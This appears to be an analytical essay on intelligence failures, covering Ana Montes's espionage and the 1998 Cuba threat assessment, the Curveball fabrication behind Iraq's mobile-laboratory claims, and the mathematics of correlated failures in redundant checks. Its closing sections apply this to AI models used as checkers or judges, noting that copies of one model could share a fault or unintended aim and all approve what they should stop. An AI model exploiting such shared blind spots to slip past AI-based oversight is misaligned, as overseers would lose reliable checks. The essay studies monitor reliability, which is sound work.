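A DIA colleague became suspicious. Earlier that month, a group of retired American officers had toured Cuba with the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank. Montes had arranged for government officials to hear about the trip on 23 February, the day before the attack. Shortly afterwards, a think tank representative told the press that the US government shared the blame. The colleague also knew that Montes opposed American policy on Cuba, and had heard that she left the Pentagon early, upset after a telephone call.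 He thought that Cuban intelligence had arranged these events to influence American opinion, and that Montes was involved.

He reported this in April. A DIA investigator interviewed her on 13 November. At first she took it for a routine security interview, and she relaxed when she realised it was about the aircraft. She answered every question satisfactorily, and other officials who knew about the February meeting confirmed her account. The investigator could not substantiate the allegation and took it no further.

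The colleague was right about Montes, but his evidence was weak. Arranging such a meeting was a normal part of her work, and many loyal people disliked the policy. The inquiry could confirm her account of the meeting, but this would not show that she was loyal. A regular reinvestigation of her security clearance, which began that September, also found nothing.

### How the FBI identified her

By 1998 the FBI was looking for a Cuban agent in the government, and that April officials thought the person probably worked at the CIA. One important clue was a trip to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but the Air Force routinely destroyed the relevant passenger records after six months. Another clue contained the word "safe", the name of a DIA message system that FBI investigators had no particular reason to know about.

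DIA investigators began to focus on Montes in September 2000 and, by the agency's account, identified her the same day they learned the basic facts of the FBI's case. The FBI rejected the DIA's suggestion that she was the spy, and the DIA had to argue for it at several contentious meetings. An FBI supervisor later explained that his team had the Defense Department on its list but had not reached it yet. The inspector general concluded that reluctance to share information had allowed Montes to continue for years. The Washington Times dates the first suspicion of her to 1994 and her surveillance to late 1999, but the later dates in the inspector general's review are more reliable because the review drew on more than 250,000 pages of records.

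While the FBI gathered evidence against Montes, she nearly moved to the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national intelligence estimates. The council had accepted her for a research fellowship starting in January 2001. The DIA froze all transfers, which stopped her move without alerting her.

The FBI wanted to watch her for longer to find other Cuban agents. But after the attacks of 11 September she was due to start working on bombing targets in Afghanistan, and the DIA's director refused to wait. One counterintelligence official told the inspector general that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

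### The 1998 assessment

In November 1997 Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to assess the threat from Cuba. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *The Cuban Threat to U.S. National Security* (1998) is the best-known document Montes helped write, and people who believe she slanted American analysis usually cite it.

The DIA concluded that Cuba's armed forces posed a "negligible" conventional threat. Moscow had ended its subsidies, and Havana had cut the size and budget of its forces by about half. Cuba had no working submarines and probably fewer than two dozen usable fighter aircraft, and its soldiers had to grow their own food.

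William Cohen, the defence secretary, sent the assessment to Congress on 6 May 1998 with a letter that expressed noticeably more concern. The DIA correctly observed that Cuba had "acted with restraint" at exile ceremonies since shooting down the two aircraft. In the Department of Defense's *Text of Transmittal Letter* (1998), Cohen pointed out, also correctly, that the Cubans had miscalculated before and had shown no remorse for the four deaths.

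Four years later John Bolton, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, blamed Montes for the difference in tone. In *Beyond the Axis of Evil*, Bolton (2002) called the assessment "unbalanced" and said a major reason was Cuban espionage, including her role in drafting it.

| Subject | Defense Intelligence Agency, 1998 | Cohen's letter, 1998 | Bolton, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military attack | Negligible conventional threat | Reduced, but a possible danger to neighbouring islands | The 1998 assessment underplayed the threat |
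| Biological weapons | Cuba's science could support at least research and development | Concern about Cuba's potential to develop and produce them | Cuba has at least a limited research and development effort |
| Spying | Little weakened; Cuba shares intelligence with American adversaries | Concern about Cuba as a base for spying on the United States | Aggressive, and a major reason for the unbalanced assessment |

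Bolton's argument has some merit. The assessment describes one danger after another as low, unlikely or negligible. Its two-sentence passage on biological weapons covers only what Cuba could do, not what it might intend. Havana would have wanted Washington to see Cuba this way. According to The Washington Times, agency officials had also complained for years that the DIA's work on Cuba made the country look harmless.

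But Bolton made the assessment sound milder than it was. He quoted its closing warning that Cuba could do some things which might endanger American citizens, but left out its description of those activities as "detrimental to U.S. interests". He also didn't mention that the DIA had described Cuban intelligence as almost undiminished. One might have expected an agent trying to hide the threat posed by Cuban spies to soften that passage, although a clever one might have left it in to look impartial.

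The better reply to Bolton is that Montes did not write the text alone. The DIA coordinated it with the CIA, the National Security Agency, the State Department's intelligence bureau and the intelligence centre of the military command for Latin America. Cohen's letter also lists the National Intelligence Council. She could not have dictated to all of them, especially since analysts outside the Pentagon were not in awe of her.

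The agencies' agreement is stronger evidence on some subjects than on others. Satellites can photograph aircraft and submarines, and the end of Soviet subsidies was public knowledge, so other agencies could check the military judgement without relying on Montes. Biological research is much easier to hide, so analysts depended more on human sources. Cuba had run a highly effective double-agent programme against American intelligence until a defector exposed it in 1987, and Montes was later telling Havana what the Americans knew. Several agencies could therefore have agreed about biological weapons because they all lacked the same information.

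Later events mostly support the assessment. Cuba has not attacked the United States, and To Vima reports that Brian Fonseca, a specialist in Cuba and defence, said in 2026 that it would never strike first. The State Department now calls Cuba an active threat, but according to the American Security Project, the department bases this on Cuba's spying and support for left-wing terrorists, not the strength of the Cuban army.

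A later estimate, discussed by Lewis in *Cuba BW "Program" Redux*, undercut Bolton's own claim about biological weapons by finding it "no longer clear" that Cuba had an active offensive programme. Lewis suspects that the new wording was mainly meant to make the intelligence harder to exaggerate. Arms Control Wonk's *Cuba BW Effort Revisited* (2004) accuses Bolton himself of trying to distort the intelligence on Cuba, citing a Senate inquiry into pressure on analysts. According to the Arms Control Association, senators examined the drafting of his speech in detail in 2005 and heard that the delivered version differed in important ways from his first draft. An official with strong views and no secret allegiance can evidently influence an assessment too.

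Nobody has shown that the 1998 assessment changed a particular policy. Cohen told Congress that he had reviewed the military's contingency plans and found them appropriate for the level of threat.

### Why the wording cannot settle it

Suppose the evidence in 1998 supported calling the Cuban military threat either "low" or "negligible". A loyal analyst might have chosen either word, while a Cuban agent would have preferred "negligible", so readers could infer very little about the analyst from that word alone. A hundred such choices that all played down the threat would be harder to attribute to chance, but a loyal analyst who sincerely thought Cuba was harmless might also have made them.

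The inspector general reports that Montes did not regard Cuba as an enemy or a threat, so she could help Havana by writing what she believed. After her arrest, she told her questioners that she had not slanted her work. She had obvious reasons to say this, but it fits her usual caution. To avoid attracting attention, she tried not to say or write anything that the available intelligence could not support. This would have ruled out crude distortion, but she could still have left out an awkward report or chosen the milder of two defensible words.

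Other inquiries have found bias in analysis that seemed acceptable. BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report* describes an investigation of US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East. The command's published intelligence on the war against Islamic State was not "outside reasonable boundaries", but it was generally more optimistic than its analysts' own assessments. The investigators could see this because they had both to compare. An ombudsman at the ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, likewise found that published work met professional standards although a few people had deliberately introduced bias while it was being produced. In Montes's case the analyst herself was the suspect, so investigators would need to compare her work with what her colleagues would have written without her, which doesn't exist.

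Experienced readers may disagree even about the same text. In February 2026 the CIA ordered that 19 reports it considered politically biased be retracted or substantially revised. Former intelligence officials who read the three it released found no fundamental flaws in them, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*.

Early drafts, other agencies' objections and the raw reports Montes left out would be better evidence than the finished text. The government had access to much of this material. In 2003 it was checking every report she had helped to write for slant. It completed a damage assessment in January 2005 but has not published it. The declassified text of the inspector general's review does not discuss the 1998 assessment.

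People still argue about the assessment on the basis of who wrote it. Americas Quarterly's *The Spies Nobody Knows* criticises a member of Congress for quoting the assessment, which it calls discredited, in a letter to President Obama. Montes's treason is a good reason to recheck every judgement in the assessment, but its statement that Cuba's submarines were out of service was true even though she wrote it.

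## How one unverified source carried an official estimate: Curveball

Montes could influence American assessments of Cuba because she helped write them. Curveball did not help write the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, but its claim about germ weapons laboratories on trailers came almost entirely from him. He told German intelligence that he had been present in 1998 when an accident at one of the laboratories killed 12 people. He had invented both the laboratories and the accident. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, repeated the story to the United Nations Security Council.

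American analysts had some reason to take the story seriously. Before the 1991 Gulf War they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 Iraq admitted making more than 30,000 litres and loading some of it into bombs and missile warheads. UN inspectors left the country in 1998, and after that the agencies had very little reliable information. Curveball said the mobile programme began in 1995, about when the inspectors were uncovering Iraq's fixed plants. Iraq might well have responded to losing those plants by building mobile ones.

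### The Germans and the Pentagon

Only the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, could question Curveball regularly. Its officers told the Americans at various times that he spoke no English and that he disliked Americans and would refuse to talk to them. But according to Prados, he spoke to the Germans in English and Arabic. They wrote up his answers in German, and the DIA translated them into English, so the American analysts who admired his precision were reading answers that had been translated twice.

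The BND passed Curveball's reports to the Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA's branch for human sources, which circulated them from January 2000 to September 2001. When the Germans refused its request to meet him, Defense HUMINT made no other attempt to check whether he was telling the truth. One of its officials told the WMD Commission that it was just a "conduit". Defense HUMINT believed that judging a source was the analysts' job, and that he was validated if they found his reports credible.

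The collecting service trusted the source because the analysts did, but analysts normally expect the service to know something about the source. Each side therefore relied on a check that the other had not made.

Defense HUMINT argued that nobody could validate a source they were not allowed to meet. The commission accepted that this made the job harder, but noted that the CIA's Directorate of Operations routinely tries to assess such sources. Defense HUMINT could at least have warned its readers that no American had vetted Curveball. When a CIA officer raised the problem in February 2003, the Defense HUMINT division chief wrote that he was "shocked" at the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. A subordinate complained, in a reply sent to the CIA by mistake, that the agency was "up to their old tricks".

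### Technical detail and a wall

The most influential analysts worked at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for analysing weapons of mass destruction. In early 2000 they compared Curveball's claims with earlier reports and satellite images, found them plausible, and were impressed by his technical detail. American contractors later replicated the design he described and found that it worked, and satellite images showed buildings where he had said they were.

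These tests could have exposed an ignorant liar, but they were much less useful against Curveball, who had engineering knowledge and had worked in Iraq. He could describe a workable laboratory that nobody had built, and finding a real building at the address he gave showed only that he knew about the building.

Some of the evidence about Curveball himself was worrying. The American who met him in May 2000, a biological weapons specialist on loan to the CIA from the Defense Department, was there to establish whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive, but the specialist noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. In early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him.

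The commission acknowledged that these early warnings suggested an unstable man more than a dishonest one. In April 2002, another allied service raised more direct doubts about Curveball's honesty. It was inclined to believe much of what he had reported, but it had found inconsistencies and thought some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. WINPAC's biological weapons analysts knew about these concerns but kept their confidence in him. The CIA did not share its operational messages about him with analysts at other agencies, so they had less reason to object.

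Analysts also had physical evidence against the story. Curveball had built a model and drawn sketches of the Djerf al-Naddaf site, showing how the trailers entered and left its buildings. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the trailers' path. WINPAC's analysts discounted this because the rest of his account seemed plausible. They had information from 1998 that the Iraqis had once broken through part of the wall and rebuilt it. Most concluded that the wall was temporary, and some speculated that Iraq had put it up to deceive American satellites.

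UN inspectors visited the site on 9 February 2003, more than five weeks before the invasion. They found a permanent wall and nothing to support Curveball's account. Satellite images dated the wall to 1997, two years after he had lost his job, which would explain why he had left it out.

It was reasonable to suspect that Iraq was hiding things, because it had hidden a great deal before. But analysts applied this idea so freely that almost nothing could count as evidence against the mobile laboratories. When satellites failed to find one at a site that another source had named, analysts assumed that Iraq was concealing it. In a September 2001 memorandum to the defence secretary, the CIA argued that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden the laboratories. The commission found no sign that the analysts had considered the simpler explanation that the laboratories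 did not exist.

### How "could" became "has"

American assessments became more confident while the evidence changed very little. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but said they could not confirm it. By October 2001 WINPAC judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA's director, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units. Earlier estimates had concluded that Iraq could have biological weapons, but the next month the agencies stated with "high confidence" that it had them.

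They attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four, but they had not contributed equally.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | Claim | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | Iraq had several mobile units, one of them active since 1997 | He made it up |
| A civil engineer, also an asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | Iraq had transportable production facilities | He contradicted this in October 2003 |
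| An Iraqi major | One, in early 2002 | Iraq decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories | The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| A source whose identity remains secret | One | Iraq had fermenters on trucks and railway cars | The CIA later found that the information had come from someone else |

The phrase "multiple sensitive sources" was literally true, but a reader would imagine several people who had each supplied a substantial part of the evidence. The agencies also called Curveball a "credible" defector, apparently meaning only that his reports were technically plausible, which an ordinary reader could not have guessed. They did not mention that the Americans had never had direct access to him or that the Germans found him difficult to handle.

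Other routine practices made one source look like several. CIA reports from human sources often did not show whether a series of them came from the same person, so an analyst could mistake repetition for corroboration. In the president's daily intelligence briefing, frequent articles on one subject seemed to confirm each other even when they had the same source. Allied services exchanged reports, and sometimes analysis, without saying where the information came from. The commission thought this partly explained why Western services seemed to agree about Iraq. Such agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears, as the next section shows with numbers.

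Curveball's influence spread to a subject on which he claimed no inside knowledge. A senior analyst told the commission that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports reversed this shift, because the specialists reasoned that a country making and hiding biological weapons was probably doing the same with chemical ones. Much of the confidence in the estimate's chemical judgement came from the biological one, though a reader might have thought that each supported the other.

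### A fabricator who came back

The major had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Defense HUMINT questioned him in February 2002. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged that he was inventing things, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, which warns readers that a source has made up his information. Senior policymakers also heard that he was unreliable. But by July analysts were using his claim again, and it went into the October estimate.

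This could happen because Defense HUMINT had not recalled, or withdrawn, the original report, and nobody had electronically attached the notice to it. An analyst who searched a database for Iraqi mobile laboratories would therefore find the major's report without any warning. To avoid relying on it, he would have had to remember a notice from months earlier and realise that this report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the reports.

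The claim also remained available outside the intelligence system. In May 2002, the month of the fabrication notice, *Vanity Fair* published an article that quoted the major as an unnamed defector. The estimate cited this article for his information. Recalling the DIA's report might not have prevented this, because the DIA could not withdraw a magazine article, but a recall could have alerted anyone who compared the two accounts.

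Nine months after the notice, Powell's speech also included the major's claims. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings where Powell's team checked the draft. He later said he had not realised that the passage under discussion came from the major. He had also cleared the major's report for public release without recognising it.

### The argument inside the CIA

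In late September or early October 2002, Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, asked a German intelligence representative over lunch whether American officers could talk to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny all this in public to avoid embarrassment. Drumheller says he passed the warning on, but at the time he thought it was "no big deal" and assumed the CIA had other evidence for the mobile laboratories.

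By December officials expected the president or another senior figure to use Curveball's claims in a speech. On the 19th an executive assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, held a meeting to decide how far to trust the claims. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that his information had improved suspiciously over time. She also thought some of it could have come from public sources. A WINPAC analyst replied that his reports were detailed, accurate and corroborated, and questioned whether Henoch knew them well enough to judge. Both remembered the exchange as heated.

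The assistant regarded the WINPAC analyst as the expert on the case. The next day he drafted a summary that listed the reasons for believing Curveball and played down Henoch's objections, although it mentioned that the Germans might be lowering their opinion of Curveball. He sent it to the analyst to check. The commission found no sign that he circulated it further.

The Germans refused access again on 20 December but agreed that the Americans could use the information publicly if they protected the source. According to Prados, the BND's president set out his position in a letter to Tenet. Tenet later wrote that he never saw this letter and had heard only that the Germans had cleared the material. Their permission did not imply confidence in the source. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's claims and that using them on such an important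 subject needed "the most serious consideration".

The participants disagree about how much of this reached the top of the agency.

| Occasion | The European division's account | The other account |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch in autumn 2002 | The German representative told Drumheller that Curveball might be a fabricator | According to Tenet's memoir, the German denied using that word and said only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify |
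| Meeting in December 2002 | James Pavitt, head of the Directorate of Operations, told Henoch that analysts should judge Curveball | Pavitt did not recall the meeting but said he would have agreed with that view |
| Meeting shortly before Powell's speech | Drumheller warned McLaughlin, who replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true" | McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and it was not in his official calendar |
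| Telephone call on 4 February 2003 | Drumheller told Tenet that the German reporting had problems; Tenet said "yeah, yeah" and that he was exhausted | Tenet said he had called for a telephone number and that they had not discussed Curveball |

Some evidence supports Drumheller's account in the third row. Henoch and Pavitt both remembered him describing his talk with McLaughlin, and another officer recalled sending an e-mail about Drumheller's concerns to one of McLaughlin's aides, who did not remember receiving it. Nobody else could confirm what Drumheller and Tenet said on the phone. Everyone involved had a reputation to protect by the time they gave their accounts.

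The surviving e-mails matter more than these memories. On 3 February, two days before the speech, Drumheller's division told McLaughlin's assistant in writing that the Germans could not vouch for the information. McLaughlin's office therefore had a clear warning, whatever he himself knew. But the e-mail did not describe Curveball as a possible fabricator, and even Henoch's note for the December meeting suggested only that Curveball might have been "embellishing, a bit". The commission noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officers wrote it down and as it moved up the agency. It was confident that McLaughlin had heard some doubts, but less sure that he had heard the full case.

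Several officials also had only part of the information they needed. Drumheller and Pavitt knew Curveball was a problem but said they had not understood how much depended on him. McLaughlin and Tenet knew the claim was important but denied knowing how bad the source was. When McLaughlin asked about Curveball, the WINPAC analyst gave him strong assurances. Some people at WINPAC knew both how important Curveball was and how many doubts there were about him, but they believed him and did not pass on the doubts.

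### Powell's speech

To avoid this sort of mistake, Powell and his staff spent several days at CIA headquarters going through the draft and removing anything that looked weak. But they depended on the agency to tell them which items were weak, and the commission found no evidence that anyone there told Powell about the doubts over Curveball.

On 5 February Powell showed the Security Council illustrations of the mobile laboratories and described the fatal accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The paper's *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability* reported that he called the laboratories "one of the most worrisome things" in the American file on Iraq. With Tenet sitting behind him, he told the council that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness, and cited the engineer, the major and the man who had reported the railway cars.

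### The recall

For a short time after the invasion, Curveball seemed to be right. In April and May 2003, American and allied forces found two suspicious trailers. He looked at photographs of them and identified parts that he said resembled those in the mobile laboratories he had described. That May, the CIA described the trailers as probable germ weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for Iraq's weapons, later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

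Analysts who went to Iraq that summer could finally investigate Curveball's past. The supposed designers of the mobile programme had never heard of him. His former supervisors confirmed that he had been fired in 1995, the year he claimed his office had begun the secret work. A college roommate called him a "congenital liar", and his relatives said he had been abroad for long periods. Travel records later showed that he was out of Iraq in the second half of 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed the accident.

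By the end of October 2003 these analysts had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false". CIA managers were slow to agree. Some wanted the group to finish its work first, and others still hoped to question Curveball directly. When one analyst pressed the case, his office director accused him of "making waves", and he later had to leave WINPAC.

After Tenet intervened, the BND let the CIA interview Curveball in March 2004, although several senior German officers had threatened to resign if it did. In the interview, he could not explain the wall. In May the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all his reports, including six that the CIA had issued itself. When the commission reported in March 2005, the BND had still not officially disowned him, and WINPAC had not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons.

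Curveball admitted in a 2011 interview with The Guardian that he had invented the mobile laboratories. He said he did it to bring down Saddam Hussein's government. The CIA had earlier theorized that he wanted permanent asylum. When he first applied, German officials in effect told him to wait his turn, and he then offered information about his work in Iraq. He may have had both motives, but he became less helpful once he had the right to stay, which fits the asylum theory better. By 2011 he also had good reason to prefer the political explanation, which made him sound less selfish.

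### How much depended on him

The executive order that created the commission did not authorise it to study how policymakers had used the intelligence. The commission interviewed some policymakers, but only about how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgements. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) also left much of this question open, because the committee had put off until a second phase its inquiry into whether the intelligence had supported officials' public statements.

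The commission considered whether political pressure had changed the analysis and found no evidence that it had. Cirincione (2005), in *You Can't Handle the Truth*, rejected this finding. He argued that the treatment of analysts who questioned the estimates was plainly political, and that poor management could not explain why the estimates had been more cautious before 2002 under the same managers.

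His first point concerns late 2003, so it shows that managers were reluctant to admit a mistake but does little to explain how they came to make it. His second is weaker for biological weapons than for Iraq's other programmes, because Curveball had led the agencies to begin raising their assessment of the biological threat in 2000, before George W. Bush became president. But Cirincione was right that the commission could not rule out pressure from people whose conduct it had not examined. Its own evidence describes a climate in which some analysts felt dissent would be unwelcome.

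The war would probably have happened without Curveball. The claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme relied mainly on a misunderstanding about aluminium tubes, and the chemical weapons judgement depended heavily on satellite images of trucks. Without his claims, the official case would have been weaker but would not have collapsed. A senior intelligence officer for the Middle East told the commission that, by the time the estimate was being prepared, analysts were increasingly convinced that war was inevitable.

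The day before Powell's speech, the specialist who had met Curveball in 2000 e-mailed the CIA to question whether Curveball was reliable. A press account of the Senate committee's findings, *the dots never existed*, quotes a CIA official's reply: "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". The official added that the people in power probably weren't very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about.

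## Why several checks can fail together

An organisation that worries about missing something usually adds another check. This works well if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. With two circuits, the driver loses all braking one time in 100, and with three, one time in 1,000.

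But if the circuits all draw fluid from the same reservoir, a third circuit doesn't help when the reservoir leaks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concludes from experience at commercial power plants that common-cause failures like this are a significant reason safety systems are unavailable.

### A limit that more checks cannot lower

Suppose there are k checks, and each misses a problem with probability p. With probability q, something they all depend on fails and disables every one of them. Otherwise they work independently, and all of them miss with probability p^k. The chance of total failure is therefore

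q + (1 − q)p^k

If p = 0.1, k = 3 and q = 0.01, the chance of total failure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. Three fully independent checks would all fail with probability 0.001, so a shared weakness that matters only one time in 100 makes total failure about eleven times as likely. These values, like those in the worked examples below, are only illustrative.

| Number of checks | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with the shared weakness |
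|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0110 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 |

If the checks are independent, adding a fourth cuts the risk by 90 per cent. If they share the weakness, a fourth cuts the risk by about 8 per cent, and no number of further checks can bring the risk below q, the probability that the weakness defeats them all. Halving q would nearly halve the risk.

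q is hard to measure. Anyone who tested one check by itself would find that it missed 10.9 per cent of problems instead of 10 per cent, a difference too small to notice. Even a service that had put 50 cases through all the checks would have about a 60 per cent chance of never having seen the shared failure.

### Four reports or one

Independent pieces of evidence combine in a similar way. Suppose an analyst thinks the odds that a foreign laboratory exists are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. A report that it exists triples those odds if such a report is three times as likely to arrive when the laboratory is real as when it is not. Four such reports, if independent, multiply the odds by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), raising them to about 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

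If all four reports instead come from one man by different routes, the first still triples the odds, to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. Once he has told his story, the other three will arrive whether or not it is true, so they should not change the odds. Curveball's hundred or so reports on mobile laboratories therefore deserved little more weight than one.

In practice, a repeated report usually adds some information. For instance, a second service questioning the same man might catch a mistranslation. If each of the last three reports raised the odds by a fifth, the analyst would end at about 56 per cent, still far below 95 per cent. The four reports may look the same to the analyst in either case.

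### Three reviewers or three copies

Suppose one person in 100 is disloyal, independently of everyone else. If a service picks three reviewers at random, all three will be disloyal one time in a million. Suppose instead that it uses three copies of one AI model, and the model has a one in 100 chance of having a fault that makes it approve what it should stop. All three copies could share that fault, so the chance that every reviewer is bad could be as high as one in 100.

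Copies of one AI are safer than separate people where a single disloyal reviewer can do the damage alone, as Ames and Hanssen could when they sold secrets. If each reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 3 per cent with three people but still 1 per cent with three copies. People are much safer where the damage requires every reviewer to let something through.

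Full correlation is an extreme, and so is full independence. (The Cambridge Five had the same university and the same recruiters in common.) If two checkers each miss with probability p, and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is

p² + rp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, the chance that both miss is p² when r is 0 and p when r is 1. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.4, both miss about one time in 250, roughly 40 times as often as independent checkers would. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint miss about 11 times as likely.

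The formula works only for pairs of checkers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that with three or more, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. Three checkers might each miss one time in ten, with no correlation between any two of them, and all three could still miss together as often as one time in 100, or never. In the example with q = 0.01, the correlation between any two checks is only about 0.08. Most people would ignore a correlation that low, but the risk of total failure is more than eight times what independence would imply.

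### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A service might hope to avoid the problem by using models from different companies. Researchers have tested how much this helps, mostly by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models in the smaller group both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In the larger group, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

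People who answer a question wrongly can be expected to agree more often than if they had chosen at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two people who had never met might often choose the same one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern among 15 models, with those that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. But an intelligence service should not be much reassured if tempting answers explain the agreement, because whoever prepares feed material is also trying to make the wrong answer tempting.

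Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes, but some similarities had no obvious cause. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought both as independent checks would almost never have seen them disagree on those questions.

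More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same among 130 models. Their measure adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, since two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time must agree often. They compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and the researchers did not establish its cause.

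This matters when one AI model marks another's work, because the marker is most likely to approve the mistakes it would have made itself. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a more accurate Llama model. All nine judges still showed the preference, though less strongly, after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

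Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. If k judges have an average correlation of r, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

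independent judges. For this panel the answer is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Keeping only the best model from each family did not help.

Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. The comparison favours people because Kohli treated the majority human answer as correct, which would hide any mistake that most people made. Forecasting allows a fairer comparison because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three companies on 568 questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

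Chen's study directly measured how often every model fails on the same problem, using 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026. On 330 mathematics problems, the best single model scored about 84 per cent, and all the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. Estimating that rate from the correlations between pairs of models would have given 2.3 per cent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

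Whether all the models failed together depended heavily on the type of question. When 79 science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each of them right, but when the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on ten. With several options to choose from, at least one model will often guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests may hide the failures that matter most in tasks without set options, such as assessing an intelligence report.

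A faulty answer key could make models appear to share a mistake when they were right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of 15 small models on numerical estimates. Auditors flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions because their listed answers might be wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 per cent.

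Copies of one model are the most likely to fail together. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors in repeated answers from a single model, against 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. Repeated answers differ because models generate words partly at random. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two models that differed only in the random starting point of their training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models.

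The next table applies the formula for two checkers to these correlations, assuming each checker misses one problem in ten. The two papers used different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| The two checkers | Correlation | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.24 | 3.2% |
| Same model and training, different random start (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.36–0.39 | 4.2–4.5% |
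| Different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| One model answering twice (Chen) | 0.80 | 8.2% |
| Perfectly correlated | 1 | 10.0% |

A second model therefore helps much more than a second copy, but much less than a fully independent checker would. Taking a vote does not solve the problem. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent, but nobody could have identified it without the answer key.

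These experiments all measured honest mistakes. Two models might share a gap in their knowledge but not an unintended aim, and copies of one model could share such an aim even if their ordinary mistakes differed. The figures are good evidence against assuming that AI checkers are independent, but they do not measure how often misaligned checkers would fail together.

### When another guard adds risk

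An extra check can be dangerous, not just a waste of money. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure.

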